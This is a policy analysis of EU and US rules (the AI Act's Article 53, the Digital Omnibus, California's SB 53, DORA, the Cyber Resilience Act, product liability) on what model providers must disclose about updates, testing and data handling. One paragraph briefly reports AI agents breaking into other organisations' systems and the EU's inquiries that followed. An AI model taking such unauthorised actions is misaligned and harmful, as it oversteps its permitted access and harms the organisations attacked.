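The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order providers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, it can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

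Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and plans to shut it down in January 2027, so it may never have to document the model under the Act. The first GPT-5 snapshot is dated 7 August 2025, so the grace period does not cover it.

Article 89 gives downstream providers such as the contract-review company the right to complain if a model provider ignores its duties, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. The company has to give its name, show that it qualifies, and describe the alleged breach in enough detail for the Commission to assess it. The Commission doesn't promise a decision by any particular date. It handles complaints confidentially, but a small firm may still hesitate to complain about a supplier its product depends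 on, especially if the facts would reveal who complained.

The law firm can't use this channel, because it only uses the assistant and does not provide an AI system. The general form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* also excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. If a model provider refuses to answer the company, the law firm has to rely on the company to complain.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only when these aren't enough. The office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série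 d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Commission has since concentrated on AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a spokesperson said that it could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, perhaps because it exempts testing before a model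 goes on sale. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

None of these accounts mentions a fine or a dispute over documentation for downstream firms. The Commission's priorities are understandable, but they suggest that a ten-person company's complaint about an unanswered email could wait a long time. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter that Uuk describes warns that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

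### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify it. The Omnibus left Article 53(1)(b) unchanged but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose developer made the underlying model. This would cover a provider's own chatbot, while national authorities supervise products that other companies build on the model. If an authority investigating a high-risk system can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant.

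Article 25 gives builders of high-risk systems stronger rights than other downstream developers have. Such a builder and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply with the Act. The original text named suppliers of AI systems, tools, services and components, and the Omnibus added suppliers of AI models. This makes clear that the duty applies to the provider of a model that runs a bank's hiring tool.

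When a firm turns someone else's general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must cooperate with that firm. The Omnibus specified that this includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

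The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, but reviewing supply agreements is not among them. The contract-review company would probably gain these rights only if it adapted its assistant for a use such as screening job applicants. Even then, the Act leaves the two companies to work out which information is "necessary", and a provider might offer a small customer a standard document. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for some supplier contracts, which would help firms that can't afford to negotiate their own.

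### American rules

No general US federal law gives downstream developers a right like the one in Article 53(1)(b). California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, which makes it similar to Annex XII. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

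The contract-review company can read the published report, but SB 53 gives it no right to question the provider. Revising a filter or shortening the default answer would probably not count as a substantial modification.

New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it to follow California's law more closely. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

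Colorado came closer to the European approach. Its 2024 law required developers of high-risk systems to give the businesses using them information about training data, known limitations, evaluation and proper use, and to warn them about known risks of discrimination. The state postponed that law before it took effect, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law still requires developers to document their systems for the businesses that use them, but it concerns important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so it would not help with supply agreements. State laws may also change again, because an executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

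The federal government gets more information as a customer. Purchasing guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to require notice before suppliers add new AI features. Guidance from December 2025 tells agencies buying language models to ask for acceptable use policies, documentation such as model or system cards, and a way to report problems. A small private firm can propose the same terms, but a provider is much less likely to accept them from a customer that spends $2,000 a month.

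The most detailed American disclosure rule covers health software. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified health-record systems to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including how the developer tested the tool, its known risks, and how often the developer updates it and checks that it still works. A hospital can see when someone last checked a tool's accuracy, which most buyers of hosted models can't. But in December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. The proposal shows how easily officials can come to see a long list of required facts as paperwork, even when each fact has a plausible use.

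### Rules for banks and standards for security

European financial firms have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. A bank's contract with a technology supplier must specify what service the supplier will provide and where it will process data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set performance targets, give the bank audit rights, and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service.

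DORA doesn't directly regulate the model provider's dealings with the contract-review company. But if a bank bought the assistant for an important function, the company would have to promise the bank what DORA requires, and it would need matching promises from the provider. A provider that already sells to banks has presumably drafted such terms, so it could offer them to smaller customers too.

In guidance from 2011, American bank supervisors similarly told banks to get test results from model suppliers, and to expect those suppliers to monitor performance and share what they found. The supervisors replaced this guidance in April 2026 and excluded generative AI from the new version's scope, saying it was changing too quickly. A bank can still ask a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic for test results, but it can no longer cite the 2011 guidance.

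The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours, and to inform affected users. Most other duties begin in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Customers of a hosted model would benefit from the same separation, because they could accept a fix that protects against hidden instructions without also accepting a new writing style.

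The Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out services that run entirely online, so it probably doesn't cover the hosted model. The Act could cover the contract-review company if it sold an add-in that lawyers install in their word processor. The company would then have to take care in choosing the components it built in, but that duty wouldn't give it a right to the provider's test results.

The most useful wording on model updates is in the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for a technical specification and later a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat their security tests. They should also help the firms running AI systems to evaluate changes, for example by offering preview access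 and versioned APIs. When they share parts of a model, they should release hashes so that recipients can check those parts.

These provisions would have helped customers of gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, who lost access to the old version on the day Google redirected its name to a new one. But neither the code nor the standard defines a "major" update precisely enough to settle a dispute over whether a change qualifies, and no regulator punishes providers that ignore them. The provisions would be more effective as contract terms. A law firm could ask whether the provider follows EN 304 223, and a provider that wrongly answered "yes" would then have made a false statement to a buyer.

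### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes information more useful after something has gone wrong. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by its failure to supply a necessary security update, if it still controls the software. Providers of hosted models keep that control for as long as customers use the models.

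Suppose a small firm builds a medication app on a hosted model, and an unannounced update to the model makes the app recommend double doses. An injured patient could sue the firm and probably the provider too, because the Directive counts a digital service as a component if the product needs it to work, and a component's maker can be held liable. The provider could not use its standard liability cap against the patient.

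If the patient showed that the claim was plausible, the court could order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant failed to comply, the court would presume that the product was defective. The small firm might be unable to comply, because the record of the update may exist only on the provider's servers. It should therefore try to get a contract that lets it obtain the provider's logs after an accident.

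The Directive would not help the law firm's client if the assistant missed an unlimited-liability clause. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A company that loses $3 million on a contract has to rely on contract law or ordinary negligence. The Directive gives providers a reason to keep good records of their updates, but it doesn't give business customers a right to see those records.

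### What each party is owed

The table combines these rules. The EU entries assume a recent model, and entries that mention the Code apply only to companies that signed the relevant chapter.

| Information | Public | Downstream developer | Client | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update history | In California, a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | In the EU, current documentation, but no notice of changes | Nothing directly; EU banks must get notice of material developments from suppliers of critical services | Documentation on request; under the Code, a dated changelog for the riskiest models |
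| Security testing | Summaries of severe-risk assessments for the most advanced models | In the EU, the model's limitations; under the Code, an answer to further questions within 14 days | Nothing directly; EU banks get audit rights for critical services | Under the Code, full risk reports and notice of serious incidents |
| Privacy properties | In the EU, a summary of training content | In the EU, the type and origin of training data; GDPR terms for personal data | GDPR terms for personal data, through the developer; nothing comparable for commercial secrets | Details of training data on request; reports of personal data breaches |

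The largest gap is notice of updates. Outside banking and a few other sectors, a provider can change a filter, a system prompt or the amount of computation behind each answer without telling the firms whose products depend on the model. Requiring notice in more sectors would fill this gap fairly well, because the provider knows when it makes a change and can easily report the date.

The Commission may be able to require these disclosures without a new law, because Article 53 allows it to amend Annex XII in response to technological developments. It could add which model snapshot produced each published test result, dated notices of changes that may affect answers, and success rates for attacks that use hidden instructions. It could also revise the Code's form so that developers receive evidence of authenticity. Providers might object that filters and system prompts are not part of the model,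 so a rule covering them would be safer in legislation.

Data handling needs a different solution. Annex XII covers how a provider built a model, but storage periods depend on the service that runs it and can differ between hosts selling the same model. A useful rule would therefore cover inference hosts as well as model developers. It would also apply to all business text, including commercial details that the GDPR doesn't protect.

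A mandate does little if nobody checks what providers disclose. Extending the rules to every filter change without adding staff would stretch the AI Office further. A shared auditor's report would do some of this checking for the regulator.

The law firm would still depend on the ten-person company to pass on information. A rule could let downstream developers give clients any update notice, test result or storage term that affects the clients' own work. The company could then attach the provider's answer to the questionnaire and name the model snapshot the answer describes.
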